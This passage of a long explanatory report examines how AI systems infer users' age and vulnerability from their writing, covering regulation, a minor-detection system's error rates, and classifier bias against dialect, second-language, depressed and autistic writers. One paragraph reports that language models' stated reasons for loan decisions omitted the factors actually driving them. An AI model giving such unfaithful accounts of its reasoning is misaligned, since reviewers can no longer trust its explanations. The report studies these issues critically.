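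European regulators take a similar line on age checks. In the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025), the EU's data protection authorities ask services to show that a check is necessary and to choose the least intrusive measure that works. A service that checked everyone's age before showing content suitable for all audiences would not meet that standard. *Age appropriate application*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, allows a service to use AI to estimate users' ages from how they use it. The service must tell users in advance, collect as little data as possible and use the data for nothing else. If it can't estimate age with enough certainty for the risks involved, it can reduce the risks, gather better evidence or give every user the protections meant for children. Both documents are about personal data, so they don't settle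 what an assistant should say about sleeping tablets.

### How the limits work in practice

Zhang and colleagues built most of these limits into their system for detecting minors in Chinese dialogues. Its first step is a gate that controls whether the system estimates age at all. The gate should open when a request concerns the speaker's likely age, stage of schooling or exposure to a risk specific to minors. It shouldn't open for a discussion of education, a single school-related word or a single emotional sentence, though several weak signals that agree may be enough.

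Once the gate is open, the system determines whom each cue is about. It sets aside cues about other people or the user's past, along with the assistant's earlier speculation. Direct evidence must be a quotation, or nearly one, that a reviewer could find in the current dialogue. The system stores its summaries separately so that a guess can't later be mistaken for something the user said.

Strong cues, such as a school assignment the speaker has to complete or a settled adult responsibility, take priority over weak ones, such as emotion, family conflict and communication style. When the evidence is thin, the default answer is "not a minor".

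Suppose this system received Tigist's message about the tablets. Her one mention of a teacher shouldn't open the gate. If it did, checking whom the cue is about wouldn't help her, because the teacher is hers. Her night work is good evidence that she is an adult, but the system has to recognise "this life of nights" as a reference to a job. If it doesn't, the evidence is thin and the default leaves her account unchanged. The quotation rule wouldn't prevent the other mistake, the false alarm about suicide, because the system could quote "finish with this life" from her message.

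### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues generated 8,328 dialogues, about half from anonymised requests for psychological help and the rest from topics in school textbooks and in adult courses and exams. They kept 1,665 for the final test, 833 with minors and 832 with adults. Speakers in the training dialogues clearly stated their age or stage of life, but those in the test dialogues never did. The test deliberately used adults who could be mistaken for minors, such as university students and young people with adolescent-sounding troubles.

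The researchers compared their method with direct prompting, in which the same Gemini model received the dialogue and instructions but none of the method's other components. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the table, recall is the share of minors the system identified. The false positive rates follow from the other two columns and the numbers of minors and adults.

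| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.83 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6% |
| Full method without contextual support | 0.87 | 0.92 | 14% |
| Full method without the quotation rule | 0.94 | 0.86 | 5% |

Contextual support (similar past cases, information about timing, and rules for the task) prevented many of the wrong flags. The quotation rule mostly helped the system find minors, and the system wrongly flagged slightly more adults with the rule than without it. The rule's value to people like Tigist therefore depends on whether a reviewer can use the quotations to spot a mistake.

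A model can quote a message accurately but base its decision on something else. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on invented loan applications, changing one attribute at a time. Three of the models approved more applicants when the application indicated proficient English, by about 2 to 5 percentage points. Two of them also favoured a formal tone, by 3 to 4 points. The models' written reasons mostly left these factors out. An age classifier could likewise quote "my teacher say ask first" as evidence that the user attends school when the grammar had pushed the score over the threshold. A reviewer who saw only the quotation wouldn't notice, but a matched-pair test could reveal it.

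Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults without special expertise to judge 40 of the test dialogues, most of them difficult. Their average accuracy was 72.6%, and on the five borderline dialogues it was 54.8%, barely better than chance. Even the answers they were most confident about were wrong about a fifth of the time. The system scored 60%, 65% and 77.5% on the same dialogues in three runs, so the reviewers' average was higher in two of the three. The majority answer of all 50 reviewers was correct on 87% of the 38 dialogues that didn't end in a tie, but assigning 50 reviewers to each account would be impractical for a company.

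### What a balanced test hides

Half the speakers in the test were minors, which makes precision look much better than it would on most services. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are minors, or 5,000 out of 100,000. At the test's error rates, the full method would correctly flag about 4,520 minors and wrongly flag about 5,900 adults, so precision would fall from 94% to about 43%. Direct prompting would wrongly flag about 17,000 adults, and its precision would be 21%. The limits help, but more than half of the full method's flags would still be wrong.

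The real figure could be better or worse. Ordinary adults may be easier to recognise than the confusing ones in the test, but real conversations are messier than generated ones. A gate that opened mainly for conversations in which minors are common would also raise precision. But in a separate test, the gate opened for only 86% of the requests that called for an age estimate, and during development the selected versions also opened for 10% to 18% of requests that didn't. If the gate and the classifier erred independently, together they would find only about 78% of the minors they were meant to find.

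Zhang and colleagues give no results by dialect or disability, so their 6% could be an average of very different rates. They also didn't test the system with communication style removed from its list of cues, so that cue could be adding useful information or only wrong flags.

The rule for insufficient evidence may affect groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports experiments on five image and text datasets in which models could withhold low-confidence predictions. Withholding them could improve average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and it sometimes reduced accuracy for a group. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that predictions about under-represented groups tend to be less certain, so a neutral-looking uncertainty threshold can disadvantage those groups. They examined lending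 and predictions of reoffending under UK law, and argue that withholding uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker is legally riskier than showing them with a warning.

An assistant will probably find the evidence insufficient more often for people whose writing it interprets poorly. Treating them as adults avoids restricting Tigist but leaves a fourteen-year-old who writes like her without protection. OpenAI defaults to treating them as minors, which protects the child but restricts Tigist. New York has chosen the adult default in its new social media rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a platform there may presume a user is an adult if every check it offers is inconclusive and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor.

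### Matching the response to the certainty

Whether 43% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. An operator can apply the supporters' formula to each response separately. The weights below are invented, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

| Response | Harm prevented by a correct flag, compared with harm done by a wrong one | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
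| Answer the question and add a helpline | 99 times as large | 1% |
| Ask what the user meant before answering | 19 times as large | 5% |
| Switch to teenage settings, with a quick way out | 4 times as large | 20% |
| Close the account | One ninth as large | 90% |

Closing an account requires so much certainty partly because it may add little protection beyond the milder steps. A child who already has teenage settings gains some protection from losing the account, but can open another with a false age. An adult mistaken for a child loses access to the service. Operators should therefore judge each step by what it adds to the one before it, rather than by comparing it with doing nothing.

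On these weights, a 43% chance that a flagged user is a minor justifies applying teenage settings but is far too low to justify closing the account. Zhang and colleagues say that their system's output alone should not trigger high-stakes automated actions. Under Anthropic's similar stated policy in late 2025, an automated flag led to a banner, and only confirmed minors had their accounts closed.

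Unequal errors can change the right response for a whole group. If the false positive rate for second-language speakers were 20% instead of 6%, about 19% of the second-language speakers flagged would be minors, assuming the same share of minors and the same recall. That is just below the level needed to justify teenage settings. An operator who knew only the overall precision would keep restricting flagged users in this group.

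New York also requires different levels of accuracy for different ages. Platforms may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, but up to 15% of 17-year-olds, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). This makes sense if being treated as an adult is more dangerous for a nine-year-old than for someone a few months from adulthood. But the state sets no comparable limit on mistaking adults for minors, as Tech Policy Press points out. Independent testers must measure that error and users can appeal, but a platform could still meet the limits by choosing a method that wrongly restricts more adults.

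Severe responses also require an estimate that is consistent when repeated on the same evidence. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, asked AI models to judge the ages of children under 13 from recordings of their speech. Every model sometimes gave the same recording an age under 13 on one attempt and over 18 on another. Estimates from text may be more consistent, but an operator should at least repeat the estimate before closing an account because of it.

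### Letting users see and correct the inference

A user can correct an inference only if they know about it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents a prototype that reads a chatbot's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class and displays them beside the conversation, where the user can change them.

Many people might welcome something like this. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a research tool had inferred from their own chat histories. Across 215 inferences, average comfort was 4 out of 5, and participants were more curious than distressed. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. Some participants wanted to correct mistakes,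 including one who had made a single request that the tool interpreted as a habit. Nobody lost access to anything because of these inferences, and people might be much less comfortable with a label that restricted them.

Letting users correct a label works better for some labels than for others. If Tigist denies being suicidal, an assistant can reasonably take her word and answer her question while leaving the helpline number on the screen. But if typing "I'm 41" were enough to remove teenage settings, many fourteen-year-olds would type it. OpenAI therefore asks adults for a selfie or an identity document, which shifts some of the burden of its mistakes onto them. The European Data Protection Board wants services to offer alternatives, where reasonably possible, to people whom a check might exclude because they have a disability or lack a phone or suitable document.

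### Where the three positions part

The disagreement is partly about values. No experiment can decide how much privacy an adult should give up to protect someone else's child. But the three positions also rest on different factual assumptions, and evidence could change what each side ought to accept.

1. Does communication style reveal vulnerable users whom disclosure, topic and account behaviour miss? If it reveals very few, supporters have little reason to use it, and if it reveals many, opponents can't call it useless.

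2. Do current assistants misread dialect speakers, second-language speakers and disabled people as older classifiers did? Better models may not be enough to prevent it. Sabadin and colleagues found that more capable moderation systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in nine languages, but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

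3. How much does a wrong label cost, and how many people manage to get rid of it? Low thresholds are easier to defend if most mistakes are brief and cheap to fix. If the people most often mislabelled are also the least able to appeal, a right to correction offers them little.

4. Do the protections help the people who need them? Supporters' arithmetic depends on it, and an alert that never reaches a parent does nothing to offset the false alarms.

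5. Can an operator measure unequal errors without collecting everyone's race, first language and diagnoses? If not, nobody can tell whether the limits are working for the groups most at risk of being misread. The measurement also has to include missed cases, because Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated when a report counts only false positives.

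## How classifiers treat dialect speakers and second-language speakers

Researchers have been comparing how classifiers treat different kinds of English since at least 2019. The early tests looked at detecting offensive language and cheating, which have little to do with a writer's state of mind. More recent tests involve emotion, dementia and depression, which is much closer to estimating whether a user is vulnerable, as an assistant does.

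### Offensive tweets and suspicious essays

In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that toxic labels in datasets widely used to train hate-speech filters were correlated with features of African American English, and that models trained on the data learned the association. According to a review by Sabadin and colleagues, tweets in the dialect and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled "offensive".

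In the same year Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five different sets of labelled tweets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English, the variety favoured in schools and media. More flags don't necessarily mean more errors, because one group of tweets might contain more abuse, but the labels look unreliable. Annotators labelled tweets differently when they learned the likely dialect. Sap and colleagues (2022) later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on those annotators' labels would tend to silence Black users and leave them exposed to abuse.

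The best-known result on second-language writers concerns software that tries to detect AI-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they misclassified few essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, and both language models and people with a limited vocabulary write predictable prose. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

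The gap can be avoided. Jiang and colleagues (2024) used essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, to build detectors that were almost perfectly accurate, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. They had a large, carefully chosen sample of the kind of essay the detectors would judge. Developers of an assistant would find such a sample much harder to collect, because the assistant receives everything from legal letters to half-typed questions.

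The small vocabulary and plain sentences that mislead these classifiers could also make an adult look like a child, though neither line of research is about vulnerability.

### Anger in African American English

Emotion classifiers are closer to user-state inference because they estimate what a writer feels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. The detailed comparison covers only four, because the other three performed too poorly overall.

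The researchers had no record of which writers spoke African American English, so they measured each tweet's dialect density, meaning how concentrated the dialect's features were in it. Their software checked for about 15 features, most of which linguists had already described. Examples are "be" for a habit ("I be out every Friday"), "done" for something completed ("she done left already") and a missing "is" ("She a nurse"). A text search can find spellings of "ain't", but finding a missing verb requires software that parses grammar. For some features, the software compared how well a language model predicted the tweet and a Standard American English version of it. The researchers scaled each feature's score to between 0 and 1, then averaged the scores to get the tweet's dialect density.

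A density suits a dialect better than a yes-or-no label because speakers differ in which features they use and how often. In a rough check that supported the measure, density correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from. But the researchers classed a tweet as "dialect-heavy" if its density was at least 0.07, which a tweet could reach by clearly showing one or two of the 15 features. The label therefore covers some fairly light uses of the dialect.

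To count errors, Dorn and colleagues also needed to know which tweets were really angry. Twelve annotators labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, marking each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three were African American speakers of the dialect, whom the researchers call the in-group, and the other nine did not speak it. For the dialect-heavy tweets, the researchers used only the in-group's labels, because outsiders can misread the tone. "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to white readers but is often friendly banter among African Americans. The researchers call the in-group's labels a "silver" standard rather than a gold one because three people can't speak for a whole community.

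SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no dialect and in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had an average false positive rate for anger of 12%, compared with SpanEmo's 37%. But its rate was 2.8 times as high for dialect-heavy tweets as for the rest, while SpanEmo's was about 2.4 times as high. GPT-4o-mini looks less fair by this ratio, although SpanEmo would wrongly label many more people as angry.

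The classifiers also missed some emotions more often in dialect-heavy tweets. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often, and SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often. The missed sadness may be the more serious problem for an assistant that looks for distress. A system built on SpanEmo could treat a calm user as hostile and overlook a sad one, and both mistakes would be more common for speakers of African American English. The sadness result rests on weaker labels, though, because the in-group annotators strongly disagreed about sadness in 26 tweets and about anger in only four.

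In-group labelling is a poor explanation for the classifiers' false positives for anger. If the in-group annotators had been reluctant to see anger in their own dialect, correct detections would have counted as errors, but they generally saw more emotion than the other annotators did. The exception was disgust, which outsiders saw more often in dialect-heavy tweets, so in-group labelling may explain some of the false positives for disgust.

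#### Swearing and grammar

Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate which dialect features were associated with which labels. The classifiers' labels were most strongly associated with two features that involve profanity or slurs: the n-word, and "ass" used in compounds such as "random-ass" or in place of a pronoun, as in "I divorced his ass". The same was true of the outsiders' labels, but the in-group's labels were less strongly associated with these features.

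The researchers deliberately counted strong language in their measure of dialect density, so their dialect-heavy sample probably contained more of it than the other half. A classifier that reacted only to swearing would do worse on that sample, even if it handled the dialect's grammar perfectly. Grammar seems to matter too, because verbs without the standard "-s" ending were almost as strongly associated with the classifiers' labels as the n-word was. But the 60% figure doesn't mean that SpanEmo has a 60% chance of labeling a speaker of African American English as angry when they ask politely about a prescription.

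The size of the gap also depends on the detection threshold and the quality of the labels. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05. This very low threshold probably explains why even the better-served group had a false positive rate of 25%. A higher threshold would lower both groups' rates, but the ratio between them could rise or fall. The labels also differed in quality, since dialect-heavy tweets had one or two annotators each and the others had 3.4 on average. Noisier labels can make a classifier look worse than it is, but on their own they wouldn't easily explain why false positives rose for anger and fell for joy.

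The study is also limited to one region and one platform, and its tweets are more than a decade old. Slang changes, and people may write differently to an assistant than to their followers. The in-group labels are guesses by one or two informed readers about what the writers felt. They are better than an outsider's guesses but may still be wrong.

As a possible remedy, Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications from many communities. This training lowered the ratio for false anger from 2.8 to 2.6 and for false disgust from 2.9 to 2.3, but most of the gap remained. Giving the models worked examples, with explanations by speakers of the dialect, barely changed their overall performance.

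Finally, the researchers ran several classifiers on the full collection of 2.7 million tweets. The classifiers predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a typical correlation of 0.27. Without labels for those tweets, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the predicted anger was wrong. But errors on single messages could add up to a misleading picture of which neighbourhoods are angry.

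### Dementia screening for multilingual speakers

The study that comes closest to inferring a lasting condition is from Sheffield, where researchers are developing CognoMemory, an online tool to screen people for dementia and milder cognitive impairment. A virtual agent asks the speaker 14 questions. It might ask about recent news or their schooldays, or have them list words, describe a picture or read a passage aloud. Software transcribes the answers, and classifiers label the speaker as healthy, mildly impaired or living with dementia.

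Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, collected 263 hours of speech from 1,395 people. They trained the classifiers on 974 of these people, who all spoke only English and included 206 with dementia or mild impairment. They measured error rates on the other 421, who were all healthy. The multilingual speakers in this second group spoke English and Somali, Chinese, or another language such as Urdu, Punjabi or Arabic.

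| Healthy group | People tested | Wrongly classed as impaired |
|---|---|---|
| English only, aged about 40 to 55 | 163 | 12% |
| English only, aged 80 or over | 56 | 16% |
| Chinese and English | 47 | 28% |
| South Asian languages and English, Bradford | 51 | 31% |
| South Asian languages and English, Sheffield | 50 | 35% |
| Somali and English | 54 | 37% |

Overall, the best classifiers wrongly classed 33% of the multilingual speakers as impaired, compared with 13% of the monolingual speakers. Age doesn't explain the difference. The multilingual groups had average ages between 41 and 56, and the error rate was much lower even for English speakers in their eighties. Each time the developers tested the classifiers on part of a multilingual group, they added the rest of that group to the training data. But this added only roughly 40 people, all of them healthy, to the 974 monolingual speakers.

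#### Where the errors arise

A system that classifies transcribed speech can fail at two stages. The transcription software can garble the words of people with unfamiliar accents, leading the classifier to treat the errors as signs of confusion. Even when the transcripts are equally accurate for everyone, the classifier can misinterpret what people said.

Pahar and colleagues checked three transcription systems against human transcripts for 349 participants and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between monolingual and multilingual speakers, though this doesn't establish that the systems worked equally well for both. One system, Whisper, had an error rate of 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers. But the classifiers used transcripts from another system, NeMo, whose error rate was 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and between 37% and 43%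 for the multilingual groups. A difference that small is unlikely to more than double the false positive rate.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the sound of the recordings alone. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although it should have shown the clearest gap if accents were the problem. The classifiers that used the transcripts were more accurate overall, but their accuracy clearly differed between the groups. Both findings indicate that the main fault occurs after transcription, in how the classifiers interpret people's words.

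The Sheffield results suggest that much of the problem would remain when people type to an assistant, even though text has no accent to mishear.

The gap was clearest in the memory, word-listing and reading tasks. When people answered questions about news and school, place names were prominent in the answers of those with dementia, while healthy monolingual speakers also named public figures such as prime ministers. Healthy South Asian speakers mentioned Pakistan and Lahore. A classifier that had learned to associate place names with dementia could therefore misjudge a healthy person who mentions going to school in Lahore. The researchers suggest this may contribute to the gap, but they didn't test it by, for example, changing the place names.

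Their attempt to predict scores on a standard test of cognition showed a similar pattern. For monolingual speakers, a model that used people's words was typically wrong by 1.50 points, compared with 1.78 for a model that used only sound. For multilingual speakers, the errors were 2.39 and 2.40, so using their words made almost no difference.

The evidence against transcription isn't conclusive. Two transcripts can contain the same number of mistakes in different places, and a wrong word in a memory test may matter more than one in a greeting. When the researchers trained on an older public dataset instead, even the sound-based classifier did worse for multilingual speakers. Some participants also took the test in busy community centres with a helper present, and another person's voice in the recording could have made a healthy speaker's answers look disorganised.

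#### Why the study can't measure misses

All the multilingual participants in the test were healthy. Pahar and colleagues had hoped to include some with cognitive impairment, but those they found didn't have enough English to complete the assessment. The test could therefore measure how often healthy multilingual speakers were wrongly classified as impaired, but not how often impairment was missed in multilingual speakers who had it.

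Two different problems could explain the false positives. The classifier might give every multilingual speaker a higher score, which would wrongly flag more healthy people but probably miss fewer impaired ones. Or its scores might do little to distinguish impaired multilingual speakers from healthy ones, so it could wrongly flag many healthy people and also miss many who need help. Raising the threshold for multilingual speakers might be a reasonable fix for the first problem, but with the second it would cause the classifier to miss even more people who need help.

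The missing figure also makes it impossible to calculate the test's precision, though not an upper limit on it. Suppose 50 people in every 1,000 are impaired. At the study's error rates, the classifier would wrongly flag about 125 healthy people among 1,000 monolingual speakers and about 315 among 1,000 multilingual speakers. Even if it found all 50 impaired people in each group, only 29% of the flagged monolingual speakers and 14% of the flagged multilingual speakers would be impaired.

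A doctor can follow up a screening tool's flag with better tests, but an assistant that inferred cognitive impairment from someone's messages usually could not. For people who learned English as adults, the most relevant finding is that one tool wrongly flagged healthy people with working English about a third of the time. Its developers had recruited these people specifically to look for this problem.

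### Depression that classifiers miss

The studies of anger and dementia mainly document false alarms, whereas the concern with depression is that a classifier will overlook people who need help. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people in the United States are less likely than white people to receive treatment for depression. A classifier that misses them could widen that gap.

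The main evidence is *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), a study of 868 Facebook users by Rai, Stade and colleagues. Besides the finding about the word "I", they identified 23 negative emotional topics that people with more severe depression wrote about more often. For five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness, despair and feeling like an outsider, the link held only for white participants. A distress detector might look for just these themes. The other 18 topics showed no significant difference by race, so the study doesn't suggest that every sign of depression fails for Black users.

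Black participants used "I" more than white participants overall, but how often each person used it had no relation to how depressed they were. Uniform use within the group can't explain this, because their use of "I" varied about as much as white participants' did.

Rai and colleagues report correlations, which don't translate directly into missed cases, but a rough calculation can give a sense of scale. If depression scores and the model's predictions both follow bell curves, an operator could flag the fifth of users with the highest predictions. With the model's correlation of 0.392 for white participants, the flags would include about 38% of the most depressed fifth. With its correlation of 0.132 for Black participants, they would include about 25%, little better than the 20% that random selection would find.

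#### What the critics question

Wang notes that the model trained on Black participants' posts predicted depression better for white participants (0.204) than for Black participants (0.126), although models usually do best on the kind of data they were trained on. This result is hard to explain because the original paper doesn't give the sizes of the training and test sets. Wang also argues that the researchers should have adapted a language model to the task instead of using its stored representations of words as fixed inputs.

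De Freitas suggests that Black users may save signs of depression for more private settings. This could explain Wang's odd result, because Facebook posts would then contain few signs for a model to detect, whatever its training data. De Freitas adds that the language model in the study was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models may have been trained on more writing by Black authors. He also warns that many apps respond better to explicit statements, such as a wish to cut oneself, than to vague ones such as "I just want to suffer". Distress expressed indirectly could therefore remain hard to detect even in private.

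The marker is also less robust than it once seemed. According to Rai and colleagues, the 2021 study by Aguirre and colleagues found that first-person pronouns were unrelated to depression in people of colour. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, asked 457 American students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" slightly more often when they wrote about a sad experience, with a correlation of 0.15. There was no such link for happy experiences. The marker can therefore disappear when the subject changes, though the study didn't set out to compare racial groups.

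#### A test with private interviews

Nobody appears to have repeated the Facebook study with new users. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up, and it addresses several of the critics' points. The researchers used transcripts of clinical interviews instead of public posts, and a standard questionnaire to classify participants as depressed or not. They adapted a language model called Mental-RoBERTa to the task, as Wang would recommend, and compared it with the newer GPT-4o-mini.

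In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of depressed people and the share of other people that the classifier correctly identified. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Depressed people found, Black | Depressed people found, white | Balanced accuracy, Black | Balanced accuracy, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 46% | 71% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, trained to improve its worst results for any group | 74% | 63% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
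| Mental-RoBERTa, trained with a penalty for gaps between groups | 98% | 98% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini with one example | Not given | Not given | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The ordinary version of Mental-RoBERTa missed more than half of the depressed Black interviewees and all of the depressed Hispanic ones. The balanced accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of Black interviewees who weren't depressed, compared with about 20% of white ones. An auditor who counted only false positives would have concluded that this classifier treated Black people better than white people.

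GPT-4o-mini reversed the pattern and was considerably more accurate for Black interviewees than for white ones. This offers some hope that newer models will avoid the old errors, but the sample is too small to establish that, or to show which groups a model generally serves worse. It included only nine depressed Black people and three depressed Hispanic people, so a different verdict on one of the nine would change the share of depressed Black interviewees identified by 11 percentage points. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models inevitably miss depression in Black users because of how they express it.

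Training the classifier with a penalty for gaps between groups made it find almost identical shares of the depressed people in each group. But it did this by flagging nearly everyone, including about 85% of the people who weren't depressed. The researchers' fairness score was still close to perfect because it compared only the shares of depressed people found in each group. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally regardless of race made no consistent difference to the racial gaps.

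In one case the researchers examined closely, Mental-RoBERTa wrongly flagged a Hispanic interviewee as depressed. They suggest that informal phrases such as "normal kid stuff" or vague ones such as "I don't even know" might have caused the error. This is a guess about a single case, but many people use these phrases every day.

#### Problems with the yardstick

Both depression studies treat questionnaire results as correct. If the questionnaire works less well for some groups, some of the classifier's apparent errors may come from the questionnaire. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, a study of people in the UK Biobank health project, gives some evidence that this could be a problem. A standard questionnaire detected a history of depression in 51% of the roughly 51,700 participants who had one by the study's criteria. It was less likely to detect it in Black and South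 Asian participants than in white ones. Black participants were also less likely to report prolonged sadness or loss of interest, the core symptoms of depression in the diagnostic manuals.

The UK study suggests that some of the weak correlation for Black Facebook users could come from the questionnaire used in the American studies. It doesn't show that the American scores were wrong, because it used a different questionnaire. But if the American questionnaire did fail to identify some depressed people, classifiers might miss more people in need than the studies imply, because the studies wouldn't count those people as missed.

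### Distress in other languages

Many second-language speakers will write to an assistant in their first language when they are upset. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the effect of language from differences between people. The researchers gave two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, social media posts with matching meanings in English and Chinese, and asked them to rate each writer's level of depression on a four-step scale.

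GPT-4o chose the right depression level about equally often in English (45%) and Chinese (43%), so an operator who compared only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the errors differed. Both models tended to overestimate depression in people with few or mild symptoms, but less so in Chinese. They were also less likely to assign the higher levels in Chinese, especially to the more severe cases. With a single threshold for both languages, people writing in Chinese would get fewer false alarms but also less help.

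A Lebanese study shows how large such misses can be. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on transcripts of calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. The callers spoke Levantine Arabic, which differs considerably from the formal Arabic of books and news. The researchers classed a call as high-risk if trained operators had recorded that the caller had suicidal thoughts involving a method, an intention to act or a plan.

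The test set contained 60 calls, and 18 were high-risk. Without further training, a large model designed with Arabic in mind identified none of the 18. The researchers counted any answer they couldn't interpret as a "no", which could account for some of these misses. But the model's underlying scores also ranked high-risk calls above others only slightly better than chance, so the format of its answers wasn't the main problem. After training on 237 calls from the same helpline, the model identified 12 of the 18. A different model, trained on English translations of the same calls, identified 16.

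With so few calls, the difference between 12 and 16 may be due to chance, but the improvement from none to 12 is much less likely to be. The study didn't compare groups of callers. A few hundred calls with reliable labels made the model far more useful, but the helpline had those labels only because its operators already asked callers about suicide directly.

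## How classifiers treat autistic and disabled people

Some autistic people say that teachers and software mistake their writing for AI-generated text. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported on a student who suspected that her formulaic style had led her professor to wrongly accuse her of using AI. Stories like hers can't show whether detectors flag autistic writers more often than other people, a question that Chambers and Kelley (2026) investigated in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

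### Autistic writing and AI-text detectors

The researchers collected posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and from 12 general forums where people also write long personal posts about social situations or mental health. They kept one post per user, dropped posts shorter than about 200 words, and removed anyone from the general group who had also posted in the autism forums. They then ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, an early language model.

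General posts tended to be longer, and the detector flagged short posts more often. To rule out length as the explanation, the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to 300 words.

| | Posts | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying lengths | 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Cut to 300 words | 33,216 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a flag in the two groups after adjusting for the date of the post and several features of the text. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio of 1.50 amounts to only about five extra flags per thousand posts, and the detector left more than 98% of the posts from the autism forums unflagged.

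Small gaps matter more when a system checks the same person repeatedly. If the checks were independent, 20 checks at the second set of rates would flag 29% of the autism-forum writers at least once and 21% of the others.

Predictable wording, the usual explanation for wrong flags, doesn't explain those on the autism-forum posts. It is part of why detectors flag second-language essays, but the forum posts were, if anything, slightly harder for a language model to predict. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for predictability, variation in sentence length, and average sentence and word length. They don't know what the detector was reacting to.

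The gap between the two groups may come from subject matter, since the researchers didn't match the groups closely by topic. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, suggests that gaps between groups of writers may partly reflect the conditions in which each group usually writes. Reddit forums have their own rules and habits, so the gap might have more to do with the forums than with autism.

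Forum membership is also a weak proxy for autism. Relatives and other non-autistic people post in autism forums, and the general forums include autistic people, many of them undiagnosed. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one. Mislabelled writers alone would have that effect, but a difference in topic between the forums could have made the gap look larger than it is.

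Some of the flags might be correct, because some autistic people do use AI to write. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism, and found autistic users who have ChatGPT soften their blunt messages. Chambers and Kelley adjusted for whether a post dated from before 2020, when AI-written posts were rare, but they didn't report the gap for those older posts separately. AI use probably isn't the main explanation, though, because a detector built for GPT-2 would miss much of what ChatGPT writes.

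The detector's age also makes the result weaker evidence about current tools. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for two newer detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted essays it labelled "mixed". The rate for a small group can also be much higher than the overall rate.

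### Student essays with a disability record

A better test would use writers whose disability is on record. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) came closer to this in *BAID*, running four freely available detectors on about 7,400 school essays from a collection that records whether each student had a disability. The percentages below are based on their recall figures, assuming recall means the share of human-written essays that a detector recognised as human.

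| Detector | Wrongly judged AI-written, disabled students | Wrongly judged AI-written, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 19% | 16% |
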